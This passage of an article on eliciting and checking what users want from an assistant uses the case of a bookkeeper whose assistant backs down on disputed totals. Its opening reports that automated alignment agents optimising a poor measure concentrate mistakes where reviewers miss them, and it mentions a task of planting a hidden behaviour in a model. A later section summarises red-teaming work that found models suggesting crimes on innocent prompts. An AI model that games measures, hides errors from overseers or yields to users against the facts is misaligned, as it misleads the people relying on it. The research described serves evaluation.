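Searching harder doesn't fix this, because the agent compares every version with the same target. It may not even help much with the fault as the benchmarks define it. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the rankings. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, too, most of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. This evidence is tentative, because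 the audit covered only four methods per fault. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimization also concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Agents can sometimes pursue the intended goal even when the measure they are given is poor. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They got the top score on the supplied measure almost immediately, then devised harder tests and found a method that passed them. They could do this because the task description made the goal fairly clear. An agent working from the bookkeeper's two sentences could also invent harder disputes, but it would have to guess whether she wanted the assistant to be firmer or to count again.

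## Checking the result with the people who raised the problem

The bookkeeper could tell the developer in a minute whether she wanted a firmer assistant or a second count. Engineers distinguish verification, which means comparing a product with its written specification, from validation, which means asking the people who wanted it whether it meets their need. The behavior definition requires the assistant to explain how it got an answer whenever it stands by that answer. An assistant that follows each recount with twelve lines of arithmetic passes verification, but someone who asks for 40 totals a day might find it unbearable.

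Verification needs only the text and the model, so a developer can automate most of it. Validation takes the bookkeeper's time, and she can check the work at three points:

| What she sees | What she can catch | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior definition | A wrong rule or a missing exception | Wording that the generator interprets differently |
| A sample of the pairs | Wrong labels, and "better" answers she dislikes | Situations that the dataset leaves out |
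| The trained model | Unwanted habits from any earlier step | Situations she doesn't think to try |

Mistakes are cheapest to fix in the definition, but only the trained model shows what training did with it.

### Reviewing the interview

The definition depends on what the developer understood when talking to the bookkeeper, so a second person should review that conversation. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2017), in *Interview Review*, tested this kind of review with 38 students at Kennesaw State University. Half played customers, who had a week to think of a new product. The others played analysts, who had a two-hour lecture on interviewing. Two of the researchers, one a professional analyst, listened to 10 of the 19 recorded interviews. They noted every ambiguity they perceived and every question that showed the student analyst had perceived one.

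They counted 82 ambiguities. The reviewers alone noticed 38 (46%), the student analysts alone noticed 23 (28%), and both groups noticed 21 (26%). One reviewer listed 27 ambiguities that the analysts had missed and the other listed 18, but only 7 were on both lists.

The 46% is probably too high for an experienced developer. The reviewers knew far more about interviewing than the students, and many of the role-played interviews weren't realistic. The reviewers also had to infer what the analysts had noticed from the analysts' questions, so an analyst who noticed an ambiguity but didn't ask about it counted as having missed it.

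In *Interview Review* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues also had the analysts listen to their own recordings. The study involved 42 students at two universities. Of the ambiguities found, 32% came up during the interviews and 68% only in the reviews. The analysts and the other reviewers found significantly different ambiguities, so it helps both to listen again and to have someone else listen. Spoletini and colleagues propose using these ambiguities to write questions for the next interview, but the figures don't show how much the answers would improve the final product.

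In the first study, the reviewers spent about 5 and 8.5 hours reviewing 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings. At that rate, a ten-minute call with the bookkeeper would take 20 to 35 minutes to review. The colleague should write down questions before seeing the developer's definition, because the definition might make one reading seem obvious.

### Showing concrete cases

People can agree with a general rule and still disagree about what it requires. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. In retrospect, they suggested showing participants examples of the model's behavior, so that people could connect abstract principles with the behavior they produce. In their pilots, participants who saw no sample rules were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules.

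The physician who wanted fewer referrals to dermatologists also changed his objective only after describing typical patients. These observations suggest that concrete cases help, but neither study compared people who saw cases with people who didn't.

Before any training, the developer can give the bookkeeper concrete cases in two ways. One is a scenario, an unfinished conversation in which she writes the assistant's next reply. The other is a prototype, a rough working version of the product. The developer can make one in minutes by adding the definition to the current assistant's prompt, and the bookkeeper can then dispute some totals and see how it responds. The prototype may behave differently from the trained model, since models tend to apply such instructions too broadly, but it would quickly show her the twelve lines of arithmetic.

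### Summarizing what a dataset teaches

The bookkeeper can't read thousands of pairs, but a summary can show her what distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to write such summaries without deciding in advance what to look for (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2025). They distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired answers differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict which answer was labeled better). If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels can't show a preference about politeness.

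The method has three steps:

1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit.
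3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

The researchers applied this method to seven preference datasets, including one in which some annotators had explained their choices. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features seem to capture some of people's reasons, but far from all.

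The summaries also revealed a serious fault in data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Refusing a request, often a harmful one, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs of answers where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and overall performance on other tests didn't fall.

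A summary can also mislead someone who doesn't look at the pairs behind it. In another dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. In those pairs, sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Someone who saw only the summary might think the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, though three quarters of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

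The summary couldn't show whether 239 was the right total, which is a major limitation for the bookkeeper's dataset. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, and they analyzed the answers without the prompts. The summary might still include a feature such as "accepts the user's figure". If users are right in half of the conversations, answers that accept their figure should be preferred about as often as they are rejected. If they are always rejected, the dataset probably leaves out conversations where the user is right. The bookkeeper could see this without reading any pairs.

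*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) similarly summarizes preferences in a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the one against refusals that the earlier method missed.

### Letting people correct the summary

If the bookkeeper sees a wrong inference in a summary, she should be able to correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether such edits make a preference model more accurate. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies. The preference model learns how much a person values each dimension, so its inferences can be stated in words.

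The researchers tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on movies with 449. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences. One group could keep or remove each inference, while another could change its level, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The researchers compared a model that used these edits with one that used only the choices. They measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices, and asked people which model's summary of their preferences they liked better.

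| Subject | Type of edit | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited summary (above 0 = preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Movies | Keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Movies | Change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and people preferred the edited summaries in all four. For movies, keeping or removing inferences made people like the summary considerably more but didn't improve the predictions. The ratings and accuracy figures come from somewhat different settings of the model, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the result supports the doubt from the study of rewritten requirements that people may approve of a description that doesn't capture what they want.

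The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so they suit a complaint from one person. But Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test with people whether edits help when the preferences are about chatbot answers. The dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation between those answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, movies and wines. The developer should therefore let the bookkeeper edit the summary, then check whether the edited version predicts her verdicts on pairs she hasn't seen.

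### Testing the finished model

Developers can check a trained model by testing it against each statement in its specification. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies this way. Each model answers prompts written for each statement, and a judge model decides whether the answers comply. For the main scores, the judge is the company's own model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) followed Claude's constitution in 84% of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 79% on OpenAI's specification.

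A developer could test each of the bookkeeper's three if-then sentences separately in the same way, but this audit can't detect a misreading that the assistant and the judge share.

Tests with a fixed set of prompts also miss rare failures. Searching for a single prompt that makes the model fail has the opposite problem, because it often finds odd wording that no user would type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of prompts instead, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They trained a model on 1.4 million real queries to write realistic prompts for any such description. One of their two search methods works like this:

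1. The target model answers prompts from random categories, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a principle.
2. A language model reads the five prompts that led to the worst answers and describes what they have in common.
3. The prompt writer produces new prompts from this description, from versions with some attributes removed, and from further random categories.
4. The five worst results so far become the basis for the next description.

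Removing attributes helps show which ones matter. The other method trains the model that proposes categories by reinforcement learning. It usually found slightly worse violations but needed more prompts to do so. Both did much better than random sampling with the same budget of 102,400 prompts. On the principle against supporting illegal behavior, the worst category that random sampling found for GPT-4.1 mini scored −1.63, compared with 2.13 and 2.40 for the two search methods. (Higher scores mean worse violations, on a scale with no natural unit.)

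The researchers used 12 principles based on Claude's constitution and tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. They filtered out prompts that openly asked for bad behavior so that they could find failures on innocent requests. When asked for ten business ideas in the "grey market" for cars (unofficial but legal trade), Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested crimes such as forging vehicle documents. When asked in Russian about the drawbacks of Paris for tourists, Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants".

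Rahn and colleagues suspect that such failures come from accidental patterns that models learn when developers train them on separate datasets. They propose using the categories to revise specifications or write new training data, but haven't tested either idea.

The bookkeeper can also judge a category. If the search found that the assistant still backs down when "the user disputes a total and mentions an accounting qualification", she would know at once whether this happens in her office. She should also read a few of the answers, since a reward model classified them as violations. The developer would first have to extend the method, because it covers only the first message of a conversation and an assistant can't back down until the second.

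### When stakeholders disagree

The bookkeeper wants a recount and a plain result, while the student wants an explanation. Collective Constitutional AI shows what can happen to such differences when developers combine many people's wishes into one set of rules. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The participants used Polis, a website that sorted them into two groups based on how they voted.

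After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered out of scope, 275 statements remained. The researchers ranked them by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group g agrees with statement s:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.76 and pass. One supported by everyone in one group and 60% of the other would score 0.60 and fail, even though 80% of all participants would support it if the groups were equally large.

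This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Participants submitted one statement that put the common good first and another that put individual liberty first, but both failed, so the constitution included neither. If "give the total without an explanation" failed because students disliked it, the definition wouldn't specify how long the explanation should be, and the generator would set one length for everybody.

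Preparing the statements for training removed more of their meaning. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes many of the decisions involved, and Anthropic (2023) reports that the process produced 75 principles.

- *Merging.* The researchers combined similar statements, such as three about racism and discrimination. This kept popular ideas from counting several times, but it also removed the evidence that several people had raised them.
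- *Rewording.* "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original rules out two rude answers, while the new version marks the less rude one as better. Between two respectful answers, it favors the more deferential one, which could be the one that backs down.
- *Choosing prompts.* The researchers trained the model on the same prompts as a comparison model that followed Anthropic's constitution. Some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of them, and Anthropic calls this choice "likely a mistake".

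Anthropic had considered keeping each statement unchanged inside a standard sentence, which would have avoided most of the rewording. It decided against this because it knew training worked with the existing style.

He and colleagues criticize some of the resulting principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, as too vague to guide a model. They also point out that legislatures leave records that help courts interpret unclear laws, but this process left no such record of what people had meant. A developer can easily avoid this by storing the original complaints, and the answers to any follow-up questions, with the definition.

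The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the comparison model in all nine categories tested, and did about equally well on language and mathematics. But these tests didn't measure how well it followed its principles, and the people who rated its conversations were paid and recruited separately from the participants who contributed the principles. The reported evaluations didn't include asking those participants whether the model behaved as they had wanted.

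The developer has better options than a compromise between the bookkeeper and the student. The definition could require a short recount unless the user asks for the reasoning. Or the assistant could learn each user's preference. Movva and colleagues found that people in one dataset disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Adjusting only that preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions. The researchers recommend limiting such adjustments to harmless matters like style. The assistant shouldn't adjust its judgment of whether a total is correct to suit the user.

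### A review plan for the bookkeeper

Suppose the dataset again has 1,000 pairs, 200 of them borderline. The bookkeeper should first read a list of the kinds of conversation it contains and say what is missing, because a sample of the pairs can't include situations the generator never produced.

She then judges 60 pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. The developer hides the labels and shuffles the two answers so she can't simply agree with the judge. For each pair, she picks the answer she prefers or says that neither will do. A verdict counts as an error if it conflicts with the label or is "neither".

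If a share p of the pairs has errors, a random sample of n pairs contains none with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Pairs checked, no errors found | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a sample of 60 pairs contains no errors, the developer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Being equally confident that it is below 1% would take five times as much review time. If one of the 60 pairs is wrong, the limit rises to about 7.7%, but the error is probably more useful than the new figure. If the error belongs to a pattern, the developer should correct every pair that fits it and then draw a fresh sample.

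Even if she finds no errors in the first sample, the 1,000 pairs could still contain up to 48, and all of them could be among the 200 borderline pairs, where judges make most of their mistakes. The error rate would then be 24% in the pairs that matter most. She should therefore also judge 40 pairs drawn at random from the borderline group. If she finds no errors there, the rate in that group is below about 7.2%. The developer has to keep the two samples separate, because adding borderline pairs to the first would make it no longer random.

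These limits depend on her verdicts being reliable. OpenAI reported that many of the teams it funded to collect public input on AI found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. To check this, the developer could show her ten of the same pairs again a week later. If she changes her mind about one, she may have no firm preference there, and the developer can leave similar pairs out of the training data.

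After training, a program can check the totals in thousands of conversations, so the bookkeeper can focus on what only she can judge, such as tone, length and partial concessions. She should compare replies from the old and new assistants, without knowing which is which, in 30 conversations where the user is right and 30 where the user is wrong. The developer should count the new assistant's failures separately for the two sets of conversations. If there are none in either set, the 95% upper confidence limit on each failure rate is about 9.5%.

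Finally, she should use the new assistant for a week of ordinary work and save any conversation that annoys her. A saved conversation would show the developer what she said, what the assistant answered and who was right, none of which her original complaint included.

<!-- Note to the editor: this section omits the 2026 constitution audit (205 and 197 statements). The research tool refused its full text as "not to be used", and it was unclear whether that also covers the abstract. SpecEval stands in for it. -->
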